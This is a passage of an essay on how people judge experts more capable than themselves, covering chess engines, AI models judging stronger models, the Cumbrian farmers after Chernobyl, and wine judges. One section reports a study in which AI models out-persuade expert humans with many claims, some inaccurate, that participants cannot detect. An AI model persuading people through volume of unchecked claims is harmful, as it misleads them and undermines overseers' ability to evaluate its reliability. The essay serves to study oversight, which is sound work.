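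Critics pointed out that Crafty was weaker than many of the players it was ranking. When a champion saw further ahead than Crafty searched, the program would count a good move as a mistake. Socrates would make the same objection, and it is correct for any one move. Another worry was that style could affect the ranking. Capablanca was known for steering towards simple positions, in which even a great player has fewer chances to go wrong and a shallow search is less likely to miss something.

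*How Trustworthy is Crafty's Analysis of World Chess Champions?* (2008), Guid and Bratko's reply with Aritz Pérez, included the many-option formula. They imagined three players who find the best move in 90, 80 and 70 per cent of positions, and a program that finds it in 70 per cent. Every position has ten inferior moves, and a player who errs is equally likely to choose any of them. The program would count the three players as finding the best move in 63.3, 56.6 and 49.9 per cent of positions. These figures are all far too low, but they rank the players correctly.

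Guid and his colleagues also repeated the analysis with Crafty searching from 2 to 12 plies ahead. The champions' scores changed with the depth of search, but the researchers concluded that a deeper search, a stronger program or more positions would be unlikely to reverse the order of two champions whose scores differed significantly.

The result is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on the program's exact strength, but weaker evidence that the ranking is right. Crafty evaluates positions by the same rules at 2 plies and at 12, so its evaluations at both depths probably share some errors, and a champion whose play suited those rules would do well at every depth. There is also no independent measure of whether Capablanca played better than Kramnik. Regan and Haworth could check their results against Elo ratings, but their engine was about as strong as their best players, so their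 study is a less demanding test of judging upward.

### Does a judge do better on questions it can answer?

If recognising a correct answer takes the knowledge needed to produce it, a judge should mark answers more accurately on questions it can answer itself. This is easy to test question by question with language models. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models answer a range of questions and then mark the answers of three other, mostly weaker models as correct or incorrect.

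At first sight, the results strongly support the argument. On every dataset in the main comparison, all 11 judges scored higher on the questions they had answered correctly themselves. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the model Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89 on the questions it had got right and 33 on those it had got wrong. F1 combines the share of a judge's "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct answers that it marks correct.

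But much of the gap has another cause. The questions a judge gets right tend to be easier, so the other models have usually got them right too, and a lenient judge scores well wherever most answers are right. All 11 judges were lenient, passing more answers than were correct, and Llama 3.1 405B passed about 20 percentage points too many on MMLU-Pro. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would have an F1 score of about 95 on a set where 90 per cent of the answers are right, but about 46 on a set where 30 per cent are.

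Lin and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between a judge's success in answering questions and its success in marking answers, controlling for whether the marked answer was right. This partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never reached 0.5. Even strong models such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60 when marking wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions they had answered correctly themselves. So a model can have the knowledge it needs to reject an answer and still accept it, perhaps because the answer comes with a plausible explanation. Kruger and Dunning's trained students did not have this difficulty, but they were marking ten puzzles of a single type that they had just learned to solve.

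Lin and colleagues tried showing each judge its own earlier answer and telling it to use that as a reference. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and passed 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. In effect, the judges were now marking by agreement with themselves, as in the formula, and their marking was about as good as their answers. A judge whose reference answer is wrong may therefore mark down a source that is right. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved marking only for models that could answer more than half of the questions, though Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets.

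Most of the judges in this experiment were stronger than the models they marked, so it tests the shared-knowledge argument rather than upward judgement itself. It does suggest that a weaker judge lacks some of the knowledge it needs and, separately, may not use the knowledge it has.

### Earlier AI models rank later ones

Agreement doesn't help a judge rank sources that all give the same answers. This happens when a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, becomes so easy for AI models that they all score close to 100 per cent. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether a judge can still rank the models by reading how they solved the questions.

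The study used past models to simulate the problem. For each half-year, it took the questions that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly, and kept only the new models' correct solutions. One of the three older models then read pairs of solutions to the same question, in both orders, and judged which came from the more capable model. The study measured each new model's actual capability on the harder questions, which the judge never saw.

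In one example, Kimi K2 Thinking compared two solutions to a question about the energy levels of a simple quantum system. gpt-oss-20b stated the answer from memory as a standard result, while GLM-5.2, a much more capable model, derived it. The judge preferred GLM-5.2 because of the derivation, whichever solution came first. But the derivation contained a slip, saying that the squares of two numbers add up to 1 when they add up to 2. The judge didn't mention this either time, so it picked the right model without checking the work properly. When it rated the solutions separately on a scale from 1 to 10, it gave both a 6.

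To turn such preferences into estimates of ability, the researchers first had the judge compare older models whose abilities they knew. This told them how often the judge preferred the better model for a given difference in ability:

$$\log\frac{P(r \text{ preferred to } r')}{P(r' \text{ preferred to } r)} \approx k\,(\theta_r - \theta_{r'})$$

Here θ is a model's ability and k is how sensitive the judge is to differences in ability. If k is known, we can estimate the difference in ability between a new model and an old one from how often the judge prefers the new one.

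For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, these estimates had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.01 for scoring solutions one at a time and 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the old ones. The typical error was therefore about 0.5 on the θ scale, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-20b are about 1.7 apart on that scale. Comparison in pairs was most reliable for coding and cybersecurity, the only two of the four subjects where it was significantly more accurate than the baseline, in the statistical sense.

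Some of the new models were no better than their judge, so the average mixes upward and downward judgement. But the pairwise method was the only one in the study whose error did not grow as new models moved further above the best of the old ones. In coding, it also beat the baseline on all six commercial models the researchers tried, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although the judge could not see those models' reasoning.

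It failed badly in one period, early 2025, when several developers released reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer and were far better at mathematics than earlier models. Judges from late 2024 underrated the five reasoning models in the study by between 2.1 and 3.0 units. The average squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for the three new models of the older kind. Over all eight, the judges did slightly worse than the baseline. Removing the reasoning from the solutions reduced the error only to 3.37, so a dislike of long working could explain at most part of the error. The models used for calibration were all of the older kind, so the calibration could not have shown that the judges would underrate reasoning models.

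More evidence did not always improve the estimates. In mathematics in early 2026, they became worse as the judge compared more solutions. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge's biases were adding up instead of cancelling out. Shared errors also add up when a judge counts agreements. However, the study does not test the agreement formula, because every solution the judge read was correct.

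The method also needs models of known ability for comparison, especially strong ones. Leaving out the best of the older models reduced the accuracy of the estimates much more than leaving out the worst. The ability of those models had to be established first, and in this study the evidence came from answer keys.

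## Local discrimination: judging experts by watching them closely

Someone who lives near a group of experts can judge them without trying to answer any of their questions. She can compare their predictions with what happens, notice when they contradict themselves, and learn who pays them and what they stand to lose. She can then decide how far to trust their next statement, even if she understands none of the science. According to Collins and Evans, such a judge looks at the expert's manner, whether he has made unreliable claims before, whether his claims are consistent, and whether they suit his own interests suspiciously well.

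A calculation with invented numbers shows how fast this can lower trust. Suppose a farmer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the government's scientists are careful, in which case their confident statements are right 95 per cent of the time. If they are careless, their confident statements are right only 60 per cent of the time. He should start by giving any confident statement an 88 per cent chance of being right. If two such statements then turn out to be wrong, the odds that the scientists are careful fall from 4 to 1 to

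$$4 \times \left(\frac{0.05}{0.40}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{16}$$

and he should give the next confident statement about a 62 per cent chance. He needs no science to work this out. But 62 per cent is still more likely than not, so he has good reason to doubt the scientists and no reason yet to believe the opposite of what they tell him.

### The sheep farmers and the nuclear plant

The best-known case comes from the hill farms of Cumbria, in north-west England. Sociologist Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) draws on more than 50 interviews with farmers, officials, scientists and others about what happened there after the Chernobyl disaster.

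In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium out of the Chernobyl cloud and onto the British uplands. Scientists and political leaders said the effects would be negligible. Six weeks later, on 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria, and said the ban would last three weeks. The farmers could cope with that, since few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. When the three weeks were up, the government extended the ban indefinitely.

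This threatened to ruin them, because the valleys have too little grass to feed the lambs past the autumn. The government let farmers sell contaminated lambs if they marked them, but the price of marked lambs collapsed. Scientists advised the farmers to wait, saying the contamination would soon fall. It did not, and some of those who waited lost their compensation because they had not sold in time. The ban at first covered about 500 Cumbrian farms. Within three months the government reduced this to 150, which were still under restriction when Wynne wrote.

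The scientists had made a mistake about soil. Their model was based on alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants cannot take it up. The fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating the grass. The mistake took about two years to become clear.

The 150 farms formed a crescent close to Sellafield, a complex that reprocesses nuclear fuel. In 1957, when the site was called Windscale, a reactor there caught fire and spread iodine and caesium over much the same hills. Farmers had to pour away their milk for several weeks, and the authorities kept the full story secret for decades. In the 1980s the plant's operators misled an official inquiry into local childhood leukaemia, perhaps unintentionally, about how much radioactivity they had released. So when scientists announced that the caesium in the sheep came from Chernobyl,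 not Sellafield, many farmers privately disbelieved them. When Wynne's team asked why, many farmers talked about the fire, which the interviewers did not at first see as an answer.

The farmers also had newer evidence. They asked the Ministry of Agriculture how much caesium there had been on the fell tops before Chernobyl. The ministry referred them first to a document that contained only later measurements, and then to earlier measurements from the coast. The farmers concluded that the ministry was either hiding the figures or had never collected them, and thought badly of it either way. Another farmer described a day when 13 or 14 of his sheep failed the radiation test. The official tested those sheep again and got the number down to three. A farmer who knows nothing about radiation can see that retesting only the failures will lower the count even if the sheep haven't changed, because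 an animal that passed by luck never gets a second test.

Close observation also improved some experts' reputations. Scientists at the Merlewood laboratory in south Cumbria became known among the farmers for admitting uncertainty and listening, which the farmers thought government and industry scientists did less well. The farmers were therefore distinguishing between experts rather than distrusting them all.

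### Knowing sheep and knowing spokesmen

The farmers were also right about some things that didn't involve judging anyone's honesty. Scientists tested bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, by spreading it on plots of fell and fencing sheep in on them. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fell would lose condition if fenced in. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the trial, for the reasons the farmers had given, according to Wynne. According to the published report on the trial, the sheep did lose weight, but the bentonite may have been the cause. On another occasion, an official expected the contamination to fall once the sheep were eating imported fodder such as straw, but one farmer said he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw.

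Collins and Evans distinguish the farmers' contributory expertise in the ecology of hill sheep, which in some respects exceeded that of the ministry's scientists, from their distrust of the Sellafield authorities, which was local discrimination. A hill farmer from the Scottish Highlands would have known what happens to fenced sheep but had no memories of the 1957 fire, while a Cumbrian shopkeeper might have remembered the fire well and known nothing about sheep. The farmers were therefore judging upward when they disbelieved the scientists about caesium, but the scientists were dismissing fellow experts when they rejected the farmers' advice about fences.

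The farmers used one kind of knowledge to support the other. The remark about straw led them to ask "what do this lot know about anything?" This was a sensible test, since they could check the expert on the part of the problem they knew better than he did. But it is weak evidence about the rest of the problem, because a physicist who doesn't know what sheep eat can still measure caesium correctly.

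Collins and Evans also think the farmers needed someone to speak for them. The farmers knew things the scientists should have used, but they did not speak the scientists' language, and the scientists made little effort to learn theirs. A Greenpeace scientist, or someone like Wynne, might have put the farmers' case in terms harder to dismiss.

### Where the caesium came from

The scientists based their case that Sellafield was not to blame on two forms of caesium. Caesium-137 takes about thirty years to decay by half, and caesium-134 about two. Fresh Chernobyl fallout contained about twice as much caesium-137 as caesium-134, while the ratio in a typical Sellafield sample was about ten to one. Scientists called the two-to-one ratio Chernobyl's fingerprint and told public meetings that they had found it in Cumbria. Wynne reports that officials later admitted only about half of the caesium had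 come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

The same two forms of caesium can be used to estimate the shares. Deposits from the 1950s and 1960s had almost no caesium-134 left by 1986. If r is the ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 in a soil sample, corrected for decay since the accident, then

$$\text{Chernobyl's share of the caesium-137} = \frac{r}{0.53}$$

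where 0.53 is the ratio in Chernobyl fallout. A ratio of 0.22, for example, would mean that about 41 per cent came from Chernobyl and 59 per cent was older. Beresford, Howard and colleagues (1992), in *The uptake by vegetation of Chernobyl and aged radiocaesium*, estimated the older share at 59 and 44 per cent at two sites in the restricted area. Horrill and Howard (1991), in *Chernobyl fallout in three areas of upland pasture in West Cumbria*, found less of it: 17 per cent at Corney Fell, 38 per cent at Ennerdale and 34 per cent at Wastwater.

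These measurements don't support the claim in some later summaries of the case that the contamination came from Sellafield. The older caesium includes fallout from weapons tests as well as from the fire, and the figures do not separate the two. The sheep of 1986 also probably carried a larger share of Chernobyl caesium than the soil figures suggest. As Beresford and colleagues explain, much of the older caesium had sunk deeper, where plants took up less of it, and in the early years the new caesium reportedly passed into plants more easily.

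The older caesium may still have mattered. Beresford, Barnett and colleagues (2007) explain in *Factors contributing to radiocaesium variability in upland sheep flocks in west Cumbria* that the government restricted sheep because their meat exceeded 1,000 becquerels per kilogram. Two sources could together take a flock over that limit even if neither would alone.

So the farmers were right that a good deal of caesium had been there before Chernobyl and that the scientists were too sure of themselves. Those who told their neighbours that none of it came from Russia were wrong. Their memories of the fire gave them good reason to doubt a confident assurance, but they could not work out from those memories how much caesium was in the ground. They also could not know which of the scientists' earlier failures were relevant. The forecasts had failed because of the mistake about soil, which did not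 affect the fingerprint because that was a measurement of radiation. Someone who understood the science would have given the failed forecasts less weight on this question than the farmers did.

The farmers also gave two explanations for the failures that, as Wynne points out, contradict each other if taken literally. One was that the scientists had known all along that the contamination would last, and the other was that they were too arrogant to notice their own ignorance. Either is a reason to discount what the scientists said, but only the first suggests that Sellafield had something to hide.

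The farmers were also under pressure to keep quiet, because Sellafield was the largest employer in the area and many of them had relatives or neighbours who worked there. They told Wynne's team about their doubts but would not repeat them to the media. Wynne concludes that people's trust in experts comes from such ties and from their sense of who they are, and is not a separate judgment of how reliable the experts are. If he is right, local opinion reflects loyalty as well as evidence, and an outsider who relies on it has to allow for both.

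### How close is close enough

Collins and Weinel rank the kinds of social judgement by the judge's distance from the people being judged. Ubiquitous discrimination is the least reliable, with rare exceptions such as the Moon landings. Local discrimination is better because the judge has seen more of the people involved. Domain-specific discrimination, which scientists use on their own colleagues, should be the best. General knowledge of the subject does not make up for a lack of contact. American astronauts knew a great deal about space flight but had little contact with the people who carried out the first spacewalk in 1965. They seriously considered whether the Soviet Union had faked it, although they had seen it on television.

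The physicists who left Joseph Weber's 1996 paper unread were using domain-specific discrimination. The paper claimed that the gravitational waves Weber had reported in the early 1970s coincided with gamma-ray bursts, but most of his colleagues had stopped believing in his detections by about 1975. Ignoring the paper saved them a lot of work, but they would not have noticed if he had been right.

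The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine shows how badly people can misjudge experts from a distance. It began when the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested at a news conference that the combined vaccine caused autism. Collins and Weinel write that there was some slight evidence linking autism to measles virus in the gut, but none against the combined vaccine, and that Wakefield went on recommending single measles jabs. Journalists could easily have found this out, but many gave the two sides equal space. Parents who tried to judge the experts socially therefore saw a split among doctors that hardly existed. A general suspicion of official reassurances would have served a Cumbrian farmer fairly well, because he had dealt with the officials himself, but it would have served parents very badly, because most of them knew the doctors only through the news.

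Collins and Weinel suggest that training can partly make up for distance. They call the judgements of people who study how science works as a social activity "sociological discrimination". In October 1999, the South African president, Thabo Mbeki, defended his government's refusal to give the drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV. Doctors had used it since 1994 to prevent mothers from infecting their babies, but Mbeki cited a large scientific literature that called it dangerous. Such a literature did exist on various websites.

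Weinel examined whether scientists were still arguing about AZT's safety. A search of medical databases found only one peer-reviewed paper from the 1990s that concluded that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits. Hundreds concluded the opposite in the case of mother-to-child infection. That one paper had appeared in a little-cited journal with a history of publishing fringe work. It relied mostly on studies from the 1980s and early 1990s, and its main authors were sympathetic to the view that nobody had proved that HIV exists. The reviews of AZT's safety published in 2000 all ignored it. Weinel didn't need to be a pharmacologist to establish this. Collins and Weinel accept that the critics might still have turned out to be right, but a government that has to decide now can reasonably follow the scientists who are still taking part in the debate.

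### Should the public suspend judgement?

The bioethicist Jamie Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, doubts that the public can settle real disagreements between experts. In his example, from the Covid-19 pandemic, the British committee on vaccination advised against vaccinating children aged 12 to 15 because it was uncertain about safety, while the American Centers for Disease Control recommended it. Watson argues that when the people best placed to know disagree, everyone else should suspend judgement. Being humbler and more open about its reasoning would not have made either body more likely to be right.

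Watson replies to Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik, who argue that experts on matters of public interest have authority only if the public trusts them, and that they can earn this trust by being humble, honest and transparent. He objects that frauds can imitate these virtues and that openness can backfire. When hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, many readers took ordinary scientific practice for misconduct. Trust can also depend on things that have little to do with how experts behave. In one study, British consumers made fairly reasonable estimates of the safety of a genetically modified food, but their confidence dropped sharply when they learned that the government was satisfied with it.

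Much of this counts more against judging experts by how they present themselves than against judging them by years of dealings with them. An official can rehearse humility for a public meeting, but he cannot easily change what his neighbours remember of the last thirty years. Readers of the emails got only a brief look inside a community they did not know. People also cannot always suspend judgement. The Cumbrian farmers had to sell their lambs or keep them, and either choice meant acting on someone's forecast.

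Watson's remedy needs something like local discrimination too. He recommends that people form trusting relationships with experts in neighbouring fields, who are better able to judge the disputed question. A woman who asks a nurse she knows about a surgeon has already judged the nurse by getting to know her. But Watson is right about the vaccine dispute, in which two honest committees looked at new and uncertain evidence and disagreed. Someone who knew every member of both would have been no better able to tell which was right.

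### When the source is an AI system

An AI system has its own manner, at least in conversation, but that manner is a poor guide to whether to believe it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a human or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

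The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best of them could win £1,000. The AI models still changed people's minds more than any of the human groups.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
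|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to professional fundraisers.

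The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

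Changing someone's mind about a policy differs from convincing them of a technical fact. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Participants had only a short chat with a stranger and, unlike people living next to Sellafield, never saw whether any of the claims turned out to be true. But they could observe the persuader's manner and arguments, and these did not help them tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A system that knew more than any human expert would presumably be at least as fluent when it was wrong.

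People with long experience of an AI system could still learn which of its assurances tend to fail, as the farmers learned about the ministry's, but only if they can recognise the failures. Everyone in Cumbria could see that the ban had not ended after three weeks, whereas a mistake in a proof that no mathematician can follow might never be found. Developers also replace their systems often, so people may have to start learning again with each new one.

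Companies last longer than their AI systems, and people know much more about how companies behave. Suppose a company announces that its AI system helped discover a new enzyme. A university laboratory replies that it had already studied the enzyme for years and given the system its findings. Both accounts could be true, since "helped" could mean a large contribution or a small one.

An outsider who knows how companies and laboratories work can see that an AI developer gains publicity from a discovery and that the researchers want credit for their work. The outsider would also know to ask for dated records of what the laboratory gave the system and what the system produced. Those records might settle who deserves the credit, and reading them would take little biochemistry. They would not show whether the system was right about the enzyme, but biochemists could test that. If a future system's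 claims were beyond any biochemist, the company's own staff could not check them either, and even an honest announcement might be wrong.

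## Connoisseurship: judging work one cannot do

The Cumbrian farmers judged the scientists because they could not judge the science. A connoisseur can judge the work itself and ignore the maker. An architect inspecting a newly tiled bathroom relies on the hundreds of finished walls she has seen. She checks that the joints are even and that neighbouring tiles lie flush. She also checks the corners, because a careless tiler ends a row with a thin sliver, while a better one shifts the whole pattern to avoid it. She learned about slivers from hearing tilers grumble about each other's corners, and she learned that they matter from clients who complained to her about them.

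A wine critic learns by tasting thousands of wines that other people have also tasted and comparing his verdicts with theirs. He also talks to winemakers, who tell him, for example, that a smell of wet cardboard usually comes from a tainted cork. In time he can place a new wine among the ones he remembers.

The examiner who marked the proof about √6 compared it with her own. The architect and the critic have no work of their own to use for comparison, so they rely on other people's work and what others have said about it. Their standards can therefore be far higher than anything they could make themselves, but will not easily rise above the best work and best-informed verdicts they have come across.

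### Talking like a physicist

Hearing tilers grumble is useful only to someone who understands what they mean, so connoisseurship depends partly on interactional expertise. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that a community needs both its practices and its talk to develop its understanding of the world, but an individual can acquire this understanding from the talk alone. An early example was the neurologist Oliver Sacks's patient Madeleine, who was almost totally disabled from birth yet completely fluent. Collins and Evans admit she is weak evidence, since Sacks was writing about her for another purpose.

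Collins's own case shows how far such fluency can go. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, about whether it was safe to build detectors 4 kilometres long on the strength of a 40-metre prototype. Barish said that the noise in the prototype was already low enough and that the extra length would supply the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of running the detector with more light, which the large detectors would need. It had not. Barish agreed that the change could bring new noise, but only of a kind he thought hard work would remove. Collins could not do the physics, but he had found a weak point in a physicist's argument by drawing on the objections of Bob Spero, a LIGO scientist who disagreed with Barish.

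To test for this kind of fluency, Collins and Evans adapted the imitation game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. A judge with a particular expertise puts written questions to two hidden people, one who shares it and one who pretends to, and tries to tell them apart.

The first tests, which began in 2004, used colour blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it. Colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour, so they should pass as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch seldom spend much time with those who have it, so they should fail. Both predictions held. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reports that people could not tell from a conversation about colour whether they were talking to someone colour-blind. *Experiments with interactional expertise*, the paper on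 these tests, concludes that people well socialised in a group's language are indistinguishable from its full members, while people who are not give themselves away.

A later test with blind people gave a similar result. Blind participants were better at passing as sighted than sighted participants were at passing as blind, which worked only about 15 per cent of the time, according to Cardiff University. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, adapted the game for psychologists who study how experts think. They thought the original suited the study of knowledge as something social, but for their purpose it was a problem that judges wrote their own questions, since some might ask harder ones than others. They therefore asked everyone the same question, about how to cross a street, and also found evidence that people can acquire this kind of knowledge by immersion.

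Collins also took the test, posing as a gravitational wave physicist. A physicist sent seven technical questions to him and to another physicist, and nine more physicists read the two sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist. The organisers had made this easier for him by banning mathematical questions and removing obvious signs of style. In *Spot the physicist*, a reviewer for Physics World objected to the ban, after an experimental physicist in the field told him that mathematics was central to the physicist's own work. The reviewer also thought a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could pass the test.

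### Who could tell the experts apart?

A second test, in 2015, bears more directly on connoisseurship because it measured how well people could both answer questions and mark answers. Collins (2016) describes the results in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*. Nine people answered eight new questions. One was what kind of telescope astronomers should use to follow up a signal when the alert reaches them a day late. Without being told who had written the answers, the markers then gave each one 1 to 4 points, so the highest possible total was 32.

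| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

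The physicists scored physicists' answers 10 points higher than social scientists' answers. Collins marked more harshly, but his gap was 12 points. Social scientists who knew his work scored the physicists' answers 7 points higher, while those who did not know it gave both groups the same score. The ability to tell good answers from bad ones therefore seems to have grown with exposure to the field, including in people who had never practised it.

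The results also count to some extent against the reviewer in Physics World. Collins later asked two physicists from another university to mark the answers. One gave the gravitational wave physicists 25 and everyone else 18 or 19. The other gave every group between 17 and 19, so despite his training in physics he barely distinguished the gravitational wave physicists from the rest. But the questions mostly called for explanations, and a referee also has to check calculations, where training in physics would help most. The groups of markers were also very small.

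Collins made his worst mistake on a question about which sources of noise the designers of a future detector would reduce by building it underground. He gave the physicists low marks because he was sure they were wrong. He was thinking of the small changes in gravity that occur as wind alters the density of the air, which a shallow tunnel would be deep enough to avoid. This had been the accepted view ten years earlier, when he spent more time with physicists than with other sociologists. Physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more, but he didn't know that.

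He discovered his mistake only after asking around, which was possible in this case because there were physicists to ask. Collins and Evans describe interactional expertise as parasitic on practitioners, because an outsider's version of the language goes stale or becomes distorted unless it is refreshed by talking with them.

### Three glasses from one bottle

Collins could compare his marks with those of the physicists. Often there is no such authority, and then the simplest check on a connoisseur is to show him the same thing twice. Robert Hodgson, a retired professor who owned a small winery, tested the wine judges of the California State Fair this way from 2005 to 2008, as he reports in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008). He had each panel of four judges taste a series of about 30 wines. Unknown to the judges, three of the glasses came from the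 same bottle.

Hodgson tested between 65 and 70 judges each year. Only about one in ten placed all three glasses of the same wine within a single medal group. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine ratings ranging from bronze to gold. A typical judge's scores varied by about four points either way, on a scale where nearly every wine gets between 80 and 100. The most consistent judges in one year were not unusually consistent the next, so some of them had probably been lucky. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, much as the NeurIPS reviewers were better at spotting poor papers than good ones.

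Hodgson followed this with *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (2009). Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47 per cent won a gold medal in at least one, but 84 per cent of those gold medallists won nothing in another.

A wine competition is a hard test because the judges taste dozens of wines in a day and most are decent. They could probably tell a decent wine from vinegar every time. The architect has an easier task because she can measure a joint if she doubts her eye. Hodgson's results are a reason to distrust fine distinctions between good wines, but they don't show that the judges know nothing about wine.

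### Scoring a judge without an answer key

Consistency alone is easy to fake. A judge who gives every wine 85 points never contradicts himself, but his scores are useless. David Weiss and James Shanteau therefore proposed a measure in *Empirical Assessment of Expertise* (2003) that also takes into account how well a judge separates different items. They built on an idea of the statistician William Cochran, and so the measure bears all three names. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index is

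$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}} = \frac{r\sum_i (M_i - G)^2/(n-1)}{\sum_i\sum_j (x_{ij} - M_i)^2/\big(n(r-1)\big)}$$

where n is the number of items, r is how many times the judge scores each one, xᵢⱼ is the judge's j-th score for item i, Mᵢ is his average for that item, and G is his average over all of them. A judge whose scores have nothing to do with the items will usually get a ratio somewhere around 1.

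Suppose that three judges each taste three wines twice, without knowing that any wine has come round again. These are their scores:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine 1 | 92, 90 | 92, 84 | 78, 80 |
| Wine 2 | 84, 86 | 82, 88 | 86, 84 |
| Wine 3 | 80, 78 | 80, 84 | 90, 92 |
| Discrimination | 72 | 18 | 72 |
| Inconsistency | 2 | 19.3 | 2 |
| CWS | 36 | 0.9 | 36 |

Judge A's averages are 91, 85 and 79, which are 6, 0 and 6 points from his overall average of 85, so his discrimination is 2 × (36 + 0 + 36)/2, or 72. Each of his scores is one point from his average for that wine, so his inconsistency is 6/3, or 2. Judge B ranks the wines in the same order, but his scores for the same wine vary so much that the order may be due to chance.

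The index needs no answer key, which makes it attractive in a field like wine. But Judge C gets the same score as Judge A despite ranking the wines in the opposite order, so at least one of them is wrong about which wine is best. Judge C may just prefer sweeter wines. A machine that rated wines by the weight of the bottle would score higher than either judge, because its ratings of the same wine would never vary. Weiss and Shanteau accept that a high ratio is necessary for expertise but does not prove it. To decide between A and C, one would normally ask other people who know about wine, and so rely again on the verdicts from which connoisseurs learned.

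### Move 37

Those verdicts come from people who make wine or have spent years among winemakers. Nobody has yet worked out what good work looks like at a level that no practitioner has reached.

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On the 37th move of the second game, it played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Players often make shoulder hits, but very rarely on the fifth line from the edge, where AlphaGo played this one, because doing so lets the opponent take too much territory underneath. One of the two English-language commentators, a professional of the highest rank, called it a very strange move, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's network trained to predict human moves put the chance of a human playing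 it at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move.

Fan Hui, the European champion, was among the first to admire AlphaGo's move, which he called beautiful and "not a human move". He had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo the previous October and had been playing against it since, so he had seen more of its play than almost any other professional. This gave him the long exposure to the work that a connoisseur needs, although AlphaGo could not discuss its moves with him.

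The other professionals were applying a sound convention, based on what human players had learned from their own games. It was wrong here because AlphaGo could look further ahead than they could. But connoisseurs cannot solve the problem by trusting whatever looks strange. In the fourth game, after a brilliant move by Lee, AlphaGo played several moves that looked bad to the professionals and were bad, and it lost. Anyone who had learned from move 37 to trust the program's odd moves would have trusted those as well. A move that breaks a convention may be better or worse than the conventional one, and a judge who knows only the convention cannot tell which.

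Connoisseurs should still be able to reject work that fails in ways they understand. A tile that falls off the wall is a failure, however skilled the tiler, and a Go player can still recognise a move that throws away a group of stones for nothing. But connoisseurs are badly placed to say which of two excellent pieces of work is better.

### Learning a program's taste

Conventions can also move upwards if the source teaches them. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, first released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in the program's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the inferior ones it had considered. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the program could learn from examples of it and it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's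 games than of human ones.

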